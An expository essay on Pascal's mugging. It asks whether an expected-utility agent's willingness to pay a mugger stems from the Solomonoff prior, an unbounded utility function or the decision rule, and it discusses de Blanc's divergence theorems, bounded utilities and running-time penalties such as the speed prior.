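# Pascal's mugging: is the fault in the prior or in the decision theory?

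## The mugging and the three parts of the calculation

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A stranger demands money, making an absurd threat or promise without any proof. The stakes are finite, but so large that even when multiplied by a tiny probability they outweigh everything else the agent cares about. An agent that follows the standard theory therefore hands over its money. Most people think it shouldn't, but writers disagree about which part of the theory is at fault.

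The name comes from a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*. Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines that someone comes up to him and demands five dollars. If he refuses, the stranger will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (The Matrix is the computer simulation in which, on the stranger's story, we are all living.)

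The carets are Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents made of threes and more than seven trillion layers high. 3^^^^3 is the last entry in a list of 3^^^3 numbers. The list starts with 3, and each later number is a tower of threes whose height is the number before it. The whole problem arises because a very short computer program could compute 3^^^^3, given unlimited time and memory, even though nobody could write the result out in digits.

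### What the agent calculates

A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If each life saved counts as one unit, a one in a hundred chance of saving 500 people has an expected utility of 5, which is higher than the 4 from saving 4 people for certain. The default decision rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

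Let c be the value of five dollars, measured in lives, and let d be how much more probable the 3^^^^3 deaths are if the agent refuses than if it pays. Paying costs c and saves an expected d × 3^^^^3 lives. The agent should pay whenever d is greater than c divided by 3^^^^3, so it needs a way to find d.

Yudkowsky took his probabilities from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The theory needs a measure of simplicity, which Andrey Kolmogorov supplied. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop can print the nines, but a program that prints the random digits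 has to list them all. The choice of machine changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of the program that translates from one machine's language to the other's.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it takes its evidence into account. In Solomonoff's scheme, the hypotheses are programs, each of which prints a possible sequence of observations. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^-L, so every extra bit halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

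There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if every string counted as a separate program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1. We can solve this by using a machine whose programs are prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. The chance that an endless series of coin tosses opens with a given program of length L is 2^-L. Because no program begins another, the series can open with at most one of them, so these chances add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). For instance, the programs 0, 10 and 11 have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Adding 01 would count some series twice, since every series that opens with 01 also opens with 0.

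Rathmanner and Hutter also give the prior in a second form, in which a hypothesis of Kolmogorov complexity K has weight 2^-K. The two forms lead to the same predictions up to a constant factor. Both give every computable hypothesis a weight above zero, so the agent cannot rule out the mugger's claim. The formula includes the length of a program but not its running time or memory use.

### Why a tiny probability does not help

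The mugger's story is more complex than it sounds in English. Yudkowsky concedes in his 2007 post that a full description must include an outer universe able to run enormous computations, our own world as one of those computations, and a stranger in touch with whoever runs them. Suppose this story takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that the stranger is lying. The penalty is then 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so by everyday standards this is effectively zero.

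Dividing 3^^^^3 by 10^301 removes a negligible share of its digits. Even the far smaller number 3^^4, a tower of four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and the same division removes only about 301 of them. The number of digits in 3^^^^3 is itself too long to write down, so the share lost would be negligible even if the story took a billion bits to describe.

A penalty of one bit cancels one doubling of the stakes. Yudkowsky works through two smaller offers in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10^100), a complexity of about 332 bits is enough to cancel the offer, and a story about beings who run our universe might well need that many. If he offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to be more than a googol bits long. That is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no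 story a person can tell is that complex. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that the stakes can exceed the penalty only if they come from at least two successive exponentiations.

### The infinite wager and the finite mugging

Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager has the same structure. Belief in God requires a finite sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward, so any positive probability that God exists, however small, makes belief the better bet. Two objections are well known. The first is that there are other possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and since the rewards are all infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel. The second is that infinite values may not make sense at all. The second objection doesn't apply to the mugging, because 3^^^^3 is an ordinary whole number and multiplying it by a probability is ordinary arithmetic. The first is weaker against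 the mugging, since two finite expected values cancel only if they are equal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the finite version to an academic audience in a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009). The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to talk Pascal into handing over his wallet. He first offers to pay back ten times the money in it, and Pascal puts the chance that he will at perhaps one in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal sensibly answers that this is much less likely still.

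The mugger then says he has magical powers, and asks Pascal how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The mugger waits for this answer before making his offer, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days in return for the ten livres in Pascal's wallet. The expected gain is 100 happy days, minus the one happy day that the ten livres are worth to Pascal. When Pascal says he is having doubts about infinities, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal pays.

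Bostrom's version doesn't use a Solomonoff prior. Pascal states a probability, and because he commits himself before he hears the size of the reward, he can't lower it afterwards. A flaw specific to Solomonoff's prior would therefore not explain why he loses his wallet. An agent that did use that prior might well have kept the wallet, because sixty bits of complexity are enough to offset a factor of 10^18. Yudkowsky later objected to Bostrom's version on these grounds, saying he was willing to put the chance that a random person controls the simulation below one in 10^18. Bostrom's mugger could reply by raising the offer, but he would have to raise it enormously to overcome a complexity penalty.

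### Do the possibilities cancel?

A natural response is that the mugger might just as well do the opposite and kill the people only if you pay. Commenters on the 2007 post raised this at once, and one added that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all we know, cause a catastrophe in the world outside the simulation. Nobody avoids typing it, because it might equally well prevent a catastrophe.

In the notation used above, this amounts to saying that d is zero. But for this to make refusal the better choice, the two probabilities have to agree to within roughly one part in 3^^^^3. The hypotheses that he kills if you refuse and that he kills if you pay are different programs, and a difference of a single bit in their lengths makes one twice as probable as the other. The mugger has also threatened to kill if you refuse, not if you pay, so his words would have to be almost completely worthless as evidence.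 If killing after payment is the more probable, the agent keeps its five dollars, but only because of a tiny difference in probability between two claims about magic, and the same kind of difference will determine everything else it does. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an agent that really computes its probabilities doesn't try to make them match and just reports whatever difference it finds.

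Hiller and Hasan (2023) carefully defend the cancellation reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They continue Bostrom's dialogue by adding a stranger, who points out that the alley may contain many muggers, one of whom might give Pascal the same bliss for turning the first one down. Pascal has counted the remote rewards of paying but not the equally remote rewards of refusing. Once he counts both, they offset each other, and he can keep his wallet while still maximising expected utility. They add that the mugger's approach is evidence against his story, since a being with such powers probably wouldn't bother to ask for a wallet.

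For Bostrom's figures this may be enough. Pascal will decline if he thinks the bliss is at least 99 per cent as probable after a refusal as after a payment, and it isn't unreasonable to think so. With 3^^^^3 at stake, judging the two probabilities roughly equal doesn't help. The argument about the wallet doesn't help either, because it lowers the probability that the mugger has powers but gives no reason to think that what remains divides evenly between paying and refusing. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply needs the two sides to balance, and their stranger says that perhaps Pascal should take the offer if they don't. Hiller and Hasan think the sides do balance, because Pascal has no reason to favour either. That is a principle for assigning probabilities, and an agent that bases its probabilities on the lengths of programs doesn't follow it. So if the reply works, it works by changing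 the prior.

### Where the fault could lie

The agent pays because of three things together, and a change to any one of them might save its money.

- The prior: hypotheses with enormous stakes might deserve much less weight than Solomonoff's formula gives them.
- The utility function: there might be a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, so that 3^^^^3 deaths are not 3^^^^3 times as bad as one.
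- The decision rule: it might be a mistake to maximise expected utility when the probabilities are this small.

The two muggings challenge different parts of the calculation. Yudkowsky specifies the prior exactly, while Bostrom says almost nothing about it but specifies the rest. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good to him as 1,000, and that he doesn't believe in risk aversion.

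Someone who trusts Solomonoff induction may blame its decision-theoretic application rather than the induction itself. The fault could then be in either the utility function or the decision rule, and the proposals to change them are rivals with different drawbacks. An agent with a bounded utility function can still maximise expected utility, whereas a rule that ignores very small probabilities departs from expected utility maximisation, even for an agent whose utility is unbounded.

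De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that with a prior of this kind, a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded. The proof does not show which part of the calculation is at fault. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) asked which assumption to give up, and listed several changes to the utility function and one to the set of hypotheses, but not a different decision rule.

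Yudkowsky was himself unsure whether the fault lay in the prior or in the decision rule. His 2007 post first suggests that the prior may be to blame, because the usual formal versions of Occam's razor count the length of a program and ignore its running time and memory. He considers adding a penalty for computations that use a lot of either, but writes, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" He sees no reason why the world should be easy to compute. He also wonders whether he ignores very small probabilities, in which case he would differ from the paying agent in his decision rule. He is more confident that he shouldn't pay than he is of any reason why, and would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He ends the post with an appeal to any philosophers who might be reading.

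His description was more settled by 2013, when he wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that the problem seemed to him to arise from "combining conventional decision theory and conventional epistemology in the obvious way". The epistemology works well enough for prediction. No hypothesis can assign an observation a probability above 1, so as hypotheses get longer and their weights shrink, their contributions to the forecast shrink too. Utilities have no such limit, so they can grow faster than the weights fall, and longer hypotheses can then contribute more to the expected utility instead of less.

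This means the fault lies in the combination, and either half could be changed. *Pascal's Mugging*, a reference page on LessWrong, the community site where much of this discussion took place, mentions that the result can be read as an argument against using Solomonoff induction to set priors. In 2013 Yudkowsky also preferred to amend the prior, by penalizing hypotheses that give one person influence over a vast number of others. He could find no better candidate, though he admitted that the resulting state of mind struck him as odd and unsatisfactory.

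## What the divergence theorems prove

An action's expected utility depends on every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out, not only on the mugger's offer. With a Solomonoff prior there are infinitely many such hypotheses, so the expected utility is a sum with infinitely many terms. Some of these sums approach a finite value as more terms are added (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 1). Sums that don't approach a finite value diverge. For a wide class of unbounded utility functions, a Solomonoff prior makes the expected utility of every action diverge, even without a mugger.

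### An elementary series

An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, gives the simple example of a program that begins with a list of everything the agent has observed so far. The program prints the list, so it fits the evidence perfectly, however the world really works. It then computes a large number f(m) and simulates that many long, happy human lives. The list and the fixed instructions take C bits, where C is huge because the list covers a lifetime of observations, but is the same for every m. Writing m in binary takes about log2 m more bits, so the program's weight is about 2^-C/m.

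The true weight is slightly lower, because on a prefix-free machine the program must also mark where m ends. A standard code uses about 2 log2 log2 m extra bits to do this, so the weight for large m is about 2^-C/(m (log2 m)^2). The sum of these weights is finite, unlike the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which diverges.

The note sets f(m) to m^^^m, which gives 1 life for m = 1, 4 lives for m = 2, and 3^^^3 lives for m = 3. If each life is worth one unit, the third term of the series is 3^^^3 multiplied by a weight of very roughly 2^-C. Even if C were a googol, a tower of only five threes would outweigh this penalty, and 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. The later terms are larger still, so the sum diverges. It would diverge even with f(m) = m, because the terms would then be proportional to 1/(log2 m)^2, which shrinks too slowly for the sum to be finite.

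This argument assumes that value rises in proportion to the number of lives, even if the lives are identical copies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) outlines a version that works for any computable utility function with no upper limit. It uses the St Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2^n if that takes n tosses. The chance of needing n tosses is 2^-n, so each n adds 1 to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite.

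A short program can set up the same game in units of utility. Suppose s bits of code tell the machine to read n more bits (a run of ones ending in a zero) and then search through outcomes until it finds one with utility at least 2^n. The code and the n bits together have a weight of 2^-(s+n), so each n adds at least 2^-s to the expected utility, and the sum over all n diverges.

De Blanc's theorem shows why penalising complexity more steeply wouldn't be enough, even though both of these series would converge if a program L bits long had a weight of 1 divided by L^^^^L.

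### De Blanc's 2007 proof

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent puts in a number, which stands for an action, and gets back another, which stands for what it then perceives. It has tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new one, k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

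- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- There is a computable lower bound on these probabilities. Given the number n of a program, we can compute a positive quantity no greater than the probability of the function that program n computes.
- The utility of an output is at least as large, in absolute value, as some computable function that has no upper limit.

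The probabilities themselves don't have to be computable. Solomonoff's aren't, but they satisfy the second assumption because anyone can read off a program's length L and calculate 2^-L.

The proof needs a function that grows very fast. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered from 0 to x gives on input k, leaving out programs that never halt. B is closely related to the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. For any computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many values of x. To see why, suppose some computable f were an exception. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we could write a program that outputs F(p), where p is the program's own number. But B(p) is at least as large as the output of program p, so F(p) can't be greater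 than B(p), which is a contradiction.

De Blanc then converts large numbers into large utilities. He wraps each program n in fixed extra code to make a program G(n). On inputs the agent has already tried, G(n) repeats the known results. On any other input, it runs program n on k and searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the number n returns. The search always succeeds because the utilities are unbounded. If program n halts on k, G(n) is therefore a hypothesis that fits the evidence.

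Wrapping a program is mechanical, so we can compute the lower bound on the probability of G(n) from n. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1 divided by that bound, for n up to x. Since q is computable, B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, take the program, numbered x or lower, whose output on k is B(x). Its wrapped version has a utility of at least B(x), which is at least q(x), and a probability of at least 1/q(x). Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value.

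B grows without limit, so this happens for infinitely many hypotheses. A series can converge only if its terms approach zero, but infinitely many terms of this one are at least 1, so it does not converge.

Unlike the elementary series, the busy beaver construction works for any computable penalty on length, however steep, not just 2^-L. A steeper penalty makes q grow faster, but q is still computable, so B still overtakes it infinitely often.

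### How much the assumptions matter

The LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* shows how easy it is to underestimate the first assumption. It gives the i-th hypothesis a probability of 3/4^i, limits its output to at most 2^i, and sets the utility equal to the output. The utility is unbounded, yet the expected utility is at most 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 3. The arithmetic is right, but the agent considers only one carefully chosen list of hypotheses. De Blanc's agent must also consider others, such as a function that agrees with the fourth hypothesis on every input tried so far and differs on the rest. The author conceded this. The example works if an agent may give zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has refuted them, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day but one.

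The computable lower bound is a more technical assumption, and one commenter on the post thinks it makes de Blanc's result easy to "oversell". The bound has to return a number for every program, including those that never halt, and no general method can identify which those are. A penalty based on a program's length easily meets this requirement, but one based on running time may not, because no program can compute an upper limit on running time for every program that halts.

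De Blanc's 2009 paper extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives forever. The environment now maps everything the agent has done so far to its next perception, and the agent evaluates whole policies (rules for acting after any history). The assumptions about probability are much the same. The utility function assigns a number to each infinite sequence of perceptions and must be "computably unbounded". This means that for any number, some finite sequence of perceptions guarantees at least that much utility, and a program can verify the guarantee.

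The utility function doesn't have to be computable. The verifying program might never halt on some stretches, so de Blanc runs it on every stretch for every number of steps, which eventually finds a guarantee of any required size. The rest of the proof follows the earlier one. If utility is unbounded above in this sense, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is unbounded below, expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity, and if utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

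More evidence doesn't fix this. The environments in the proof predict with certainty everything the agent has seen so far, so by Bayes's rule their probabilities can't have fallen as the evidence came in.

### De Blanc's ways out

The 2009 paper ends with four possible changes. The first is to let utility depend on more than perceptions. De Blanc thinks the assumption that it depends only on perceptions may be his most questionable, and compares it to assuming that a person cares about the perception of their family and not about the family. The proof relies on this assumption because the environments it constructs only give the agent a valuable sequence of perceptions. If the agent cares about its actual family, an environment that supplies only the experience may be worth nothing. The theorem then doesn't apply, and whether the sums converge depends on the utility function. But this change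 does little to help someone who values happy lives equally and without limit, because the utilities in the elementary series depend on the number of lives, not on perceptions.

Another option is an uncomputable utility function, such as de Blanc's example of an agent that values a sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility is unbounded, but he says its expected value is finite. That is true for the sample prior in his paper, which gives program number i a weight of about 2^-i. There are about 2^L programs up to L bits long, so a typical L-bit program has a weight of roughly 2^-(2^L), and a utility of about L is far too small to make the expected value diverge.

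The example fails with Solomonoff's 2^-L, which falls much more slowly as L grows. Most whole numbers m have a complexity of about log2 m or more, and an environment that spells out m has a weight proportional to at least 1/(m (log2 m)^2). Multiplying the complexity by the weight gives about 1/(m log2 m), and the series with these terms diverges, though extremely slowly. So uncomputability alone doesn't guarantee convergence, which also depends on the prior.

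De Blanc also suggests considering fewer hypotheses, because perhaps not every computable environment should be included. He says a bounded utility function is perhaps the simplest approach, because it guarantees that expected utility converges.

Each of these denies an assumption, and the proof gives no reason to deny one rather than another. It shows only that the assumptions can't all hold if expected utilities are finite, so an agent could also keep them all and give up the decision rule that requires a sum.

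### Does this refute unbounded utility?

De Blanc's theorem does not refute unbounded utility functions in general. *Pascal's Mugging*, LessWrong's reference page, warns that people sometimes misread it as doing so, and adds that nobody has yet shown every agent with an unbounded, finite utility function to be inconsistent. The misreading comes partly from the 2007 paper's summary, which says that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The "only if" holds for priors that meet de Blanc's conditions and fails for many others.

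Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that an action saves 1 life, a 1/4 chance that it saves 2, a 1/8 chance that it saves 3, and so on. The number of lives saved has no upper limit, and the agent can value each life equally, but the expected number is 2. The standard theory, published by Leonard Savage in 1954, derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, and it required utility to be bounded. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) showed that the theory can include cases like this one if that requirement is replaced with a condition called truncation-continuity, which allows unbounded utilities with normal distributions and any others whose mean is finite.

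The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also allow unbounded utility. An agent whose preferences satisfy them acts as if it were maximising expected utility, at least when it chooses between gambles with finitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, another LessWrong post, points out that an agent with an unbounded utility function can't extend this rule to every gamble with infinitely many outcomes. Some of those gambles, such as a St Petersburg game paid in utility, have no finite expected value.

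Christiano makes a stronger case against unbounded utility, one that doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior or even on a utility function. He imagines an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, and proves that no preferences over gambles can respect this sequence and also meet two simple conditions. The first is that the agent never prefers one gamble to another while also preferring the second to the first. The second is that replacing every part of a gamble with something better improves the whole gamble. His proof assumes that the agent has preferences over all probability distributions, including those with infinitely many outcomes.

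Several commenters reject that assumption. One thinks that unbounded utilities are basically fine if extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough, and that mixing any finite number of acceptable gambles never produces a St Petersburg game. Christiano replies that his own beliefs about the world already look like a St Petersburg game, at least for the expected number of happy people. If he is right, we can't dismiss these gambles as purely hypothetical. The disagreement is therefore about which probabilities are reasonable, and de Blanc's theorem doesn't establish that either.

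### One dominant offer, or no values at all

The mugging and the divergence of expected utility are different problems. In the mugging, comparing the expected utilities of paying and refusing gives an answer that seems absurd. But the comparison gives an answer only if the terms other than the mugger's offer are finite in total or the same in both sums. Under de Blanc's assumptions, neither sum has a finite total, so his theorem doesn't show that the agent pays.

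If utility is unbounded only above, and the sum is plus infinity for every action, then all actions tie, including paying and refusing. If utility is unbounded in both directions, even the running total is arbitrary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* points out that we can push the total up or down without limit by adding the terms in a different order.

The divergence remains if the agent compares actions directly instead of evaluating each one separately. In the elementary series, the happy lives come into existence whatever the agent does, so their terms cancel if we subtract before summing. But a program that creates f(m) lives if the agent pays and none if it refuses needs only a few more bits, and so does a program that does the reverse. The first program adds an enormous positive term to the difference between paying and refusing, and the second adds an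 enormous negative one. There is a pair like this for every m, so the series of differences has infinitely many terms larger than 1 and doesn't converge.

The mugging can also occur without divergence, so a repair that makes the expected utilities converge may not prevent it. Suppose an agent values each life equally up to a limit of 3^^^^^3 lives and doesn't care about any beyond that. Its utility function is bounded, so all its expected utilities are finite. But the limit is far above the 3^^^^3 lives in the mugger's original threat, so the agent calculates exactly as before and hands over the money.

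### Do probabilities have to fall faster than 1/N?

Some people think ordinary probability theory already solves the problem. Probabilities must add up to 1, and the sum of 1/N is infinite, so the probability of affecting exactly N people can't be at least 1/N for every large N. They conclude that the probability must fall faster than 1/N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* starts with a prior probability f(N) that giving $1,000 to a stranger will save exactly N beings, and notes that the stranger's request can multiply this by at most 1 divided by the probability of hearing such a request. At a philosophical event that factor might be under 100, and even if only one person in the world had ever thought of the mugging, it would be at most a few billion. If f(3^^^3) is far below 1/3^^^3, neither factor is nearly large enough to make the payment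 worthwhile.

The post's bound on f depends on its assumption that f never rises as N increases. Under this assumption, every number from 1 to N has a probability of at least f(N), so f(N) can't exceed 1/N and must eventually fall well below it. Without the assumption, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 only implies that numbers with a probability above 1/N must be rare. We could give the numbers 3^3, 3^^3, 3^^^3 and so on probabilities of 2^-1001, 2^-1002, 2^-1003 and so on. These add up to just 2^-1000, but from 3^^^3 onwards each is vastly greater than 1/N.

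Solomonoff's prior behaves this way. Most numbers near 3^^^3 have no short description and get a probability below 1/N. But 3^^^3 itself has a very short description, so its probability is enormously higher than a typical neighbour's. The post concedes that its argument doesn't work for priors based on Kolmogorov complexity, but doubts that they make sense here, because under them claiming one more victim could make a threat more credible.

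The post replies to critics that a real count of victims would probably look random, whereas people who make numbers up tend to choose round ones. This is a fair reason to distrust the mugger, but it is far too weak to offset a threat this large. As one critic points out, someone outside our universe with unlimited computing power could simply type in 3^^^^3 as the number of people to create and kill, and the probability of that story is far higher than 1/3^^^^3.

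Even if we accept that f never rises, the mugger can avoid the argument by threatening at least N people instead of exactly N. Let f(N) be proportional to 1/(N (log N)^2). This prior falls steadily and adds up to 1 with a suitable constant, but the probability of more than N victims is then roughly proportional to 1/log N, or one over the number of digits in N. Multiplying that probability by N still gives an absurdly large number when N is 3^^^3. This f is therefore a counterexample to the post's claim that any reasonable f would also handle this version of the threat. The expected number of victims is finite only if N × f(N) has a finite sum, which is a stronger requirement than f having a finite sum.

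*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* claims more directly that a world with just enough resources to torture n people should have a prior of about 1/n or lower, whatever the complexity of n. This may be right, but it is a claim about what the world is like, and it doesn't follow from probabilities adding up to 1.

### Bounded utilities and repaired priors

Bounding the utility function has one clear mathematical advantage over changing the prior, which is that expected utility then converges under every prior, including Solomonoff's. If every outcome has a utility between -M and M, the expected utility must also lie between -M and M, because the probabilities add up to 1. The series therefore converges whatever order we add its terms in.

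No change to the prior can offer the same guarantee for every utility function, as long as infinitely many hypotheses keep a positive probability. Suppose each hypothesis leads to a different outcome, and let the utility of that outcome be 1/P, where P is the hypothesis's probability. Every term of the expected utility is then P × 1/P = 1, so the expected utility is infinite. The probabilities must shrink towards zero to add up to 1, so this utility function is unbounded.

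There are less artificial examples. If the probability of affecting N people is proportional to 1/N^3, an agent that values every person equally has a finite expected utility, because the terms are proportional to 1/N^2. But someone who thinks people also benefit from each other's company might value a population of N at N^2. The terms are then proportional to 1/N, and the sum diverges. We could repair the prior again by making the probability proportional to 1/N^4, but the sum would still diverge for someone who values a population of N at N^3.

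We can still choose a prior to suit one particular utility function. Manfred, a commenter on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, suggests dividing the weight of each hypothesis by its utility, so that hypothesis n gets 2^-n/U(n). The large utilities then cancel out of the sum. We also have to avoid dividing by small utilities and rescale the weights to add up to 1, but these are minor details. If we divide the weight of program n by the largest utility it yields on any of the first n inputs, every input has finite expected utility, because only finitely many programs can contribute more than their original 2^-n.

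This doesn't contradict de Blanc, because such a prior has no computable lower bound. Computing one would require knowing how large a program's output could be without knowing whether the program ever halts. The drawback of the repair is that it makes the agent's beliefs about the world depend on its values. Two people with identical evidence might have to disagree about how many people exist because one of them cares more about large populations.

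The divergence theorems do not establish that the fault lies in the utility function. An agent has only one utility function at a time, so its prior needs to work with that function, not with every function anyone could define. Christiano thinks that rejecting unbounded utilities is by far the easiest way to avoid the problem, but he also points out that they are a matter of our preferences, so it isn't clear that we are free to reject them. A bounded function would give finite answers to someone who thinks each additional life matters as much as the last, but those answers would not reflect that person's values.

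Changing the decision rule can provide the same guarantee as bounding utility. Suppose an agent ignores every hypothesis whose probability is below some threshold t. At most 1/t hypotheses can reach the threshold, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. The agent therefore adds up finitely many finite numbers, so the result is finite for every prior and every utility function, even an unbounded one.

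## The case against the prior: it ignores running time

Simulating 3^^^^3 people takes at least 3^^^^3 steps of computation, but the probability Solomonoff's prior gives a program depends only on the program's length. A short program that runs for 3^^^^3 steps therefore gets the same probability as one of equal length that stops after a thousand. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter concluded that Pascal's mugging refutes the Solomonoff prior. If so, the agent can keep its unbounded utility function and still maximise expected utility, but with a different prior. The commenter added that the theorems about how well Solomonoff induction predicts also don't account for computing resources, and admitted having no replacement for the prior.

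This objection predates Pascal's mugging. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that Solomonoff's prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He was concerned with prediction, not with threats from strangers, so people who want to penalize running time can say that they didn't invent the penalty just to get rid of the mugger.

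The simplest version gives a program of length L that runs for t steps a weight of 2^-L/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does making the program one bit longer. The mugger's story needs at least 3^^^^3 steps, so its weight is at most 2^-L/3^^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^^3 lives gives an expected value of at most 2^-L lives, which is about 10^-301 of a life if L is 1,000. The mugger can't improve his offer by naming a larger number.

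### Levin search and the speed prior

Dividing by t goes back to a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search looks for a program that solves a problem by running all programs side by side, giving each L-bit program a share 2^-L of the computing time. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after about 2^L × t steps in total. The logarithm of that total, L + log2 t, is the program's Levin complexity. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Levin complexity of 30, and so does a 25-bit program that runs for 32 steps. Raising 2 to the negative of the Levin complexity gives 2^-L/t.

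Schmidhuber derived his speed prior from a postulate about the fastest possible method of computing everything, which he stated in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). Under the postulate, all the outputs this method can't reach within time T should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to T. His method is a form of Levin search that runs in phases, each about twice as long as the one before, and he gives phase i a weight of 2^-i. A program of length L and running time t first finishes in phase L + log2 t, and it counts with weight 2^-L in that phase and every later one. Adding up the phases gives about 2 × 2^-2L/t, so the speed prior penalizes length twice and time once. The second penalty for length doesn't affect the arguments below, so they use the simpler 2^-L/t.

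Another LessWrong commenter proposed a harsher penalty, in which each step of a computation has a small chance, 1/R, of making the whole computation fail. The chance of surviving t steps is (1 - 1/R)^t, or roughly e^(-t/R), and the program's weight is 2^-L times this chance. The penalty barely affects computations much shorter than R steps, but makes much longer ones practically impossible. The commenter suggested that R should reflect the agent's evidence about its surroundings, such as how long the universe is likely to last, and should rise as the agent watches computers run for longer without breaking down.

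### When the penalty works

Suppose that the utility of a world is never more than c times the number of steps it takes to compute, for some constant c. If utility is the number of lives, and simulating a life takes at least s steps, then c is 1/s. Each program's contribution to the expected utility is its weight times its utility:

(2^-L/t) × U ≤ (2^-L/t) × ct = c × 2^-L

The running time cancels, and the weights 2^-L add up to at most 1 on a prefix-free machine, so the whole sum is at most c. The same argument works for negative utilities if we take absolute values.

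The agent still has to rescale after discarding the programs that don't fit its evidence. It divides by w, the total weight of the programs that remain, so the limit on its expected utility is c/w. This limit is finite, but it may be very large because w may be very small.

With per-step failure, t × e^(-t/R) has a maximum of R/e, at t = R. Before rescaling, the expected utility is therefore at most about 0.37 × c × R. This is also finite, but it depends on R, and the agent can hardly be certain of R. If it gives a probability of 2^-1000 to the hypothesis that R is as large as the number of steps the mugger needs, the mugger's computation has a chance of at least about 0.37 × 2^-1000 of running to the end. Multiplied by 3^^^^3, this is still enormous. Evidence about how long our universe will last doesn't help much, because the mugger claims to be using a computer outside it. So the variant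 stops the mugging only if the agent treats R as certain, or gives large values of R a probability that falls about as fast as R rises. The second option is the original problem again, with R in place of the number of victims.

### When it fails

The proof requires that utility grow no faster than running time, but for some agents it grows much faster. An agent might, for example, value what it perceives, and assign utility m^^^m to perceiving a message that m^^^m people have been saved. A program can print "3^^^3" in a few steps, without saving anybody or even computing the number.

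The sum diverges if, for every n, some n-bit message is worth at least 2^n × n^3. Printing an n-bit message takes roughly n steps and a program of about n bits, plus 2 log2 n bits to mark where the message ends. Its weight is therefore about 2^-n/n^3, multiplied by a constant for the instructions and the record of past observations. If the condition holds, infinitely many terms are at least as large as that constant. De Blanc's theorem may not apply to a prior that penalizes running time, but the result is the same for an agent like this one.

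An agent that receives at most c units of reward for each symbol it perceives is safe, because a program can print at most one symbol per step. So the repair depends on both a change to the prior and an assumption that the utility of each step of computation is bounded, though total utility need not be.

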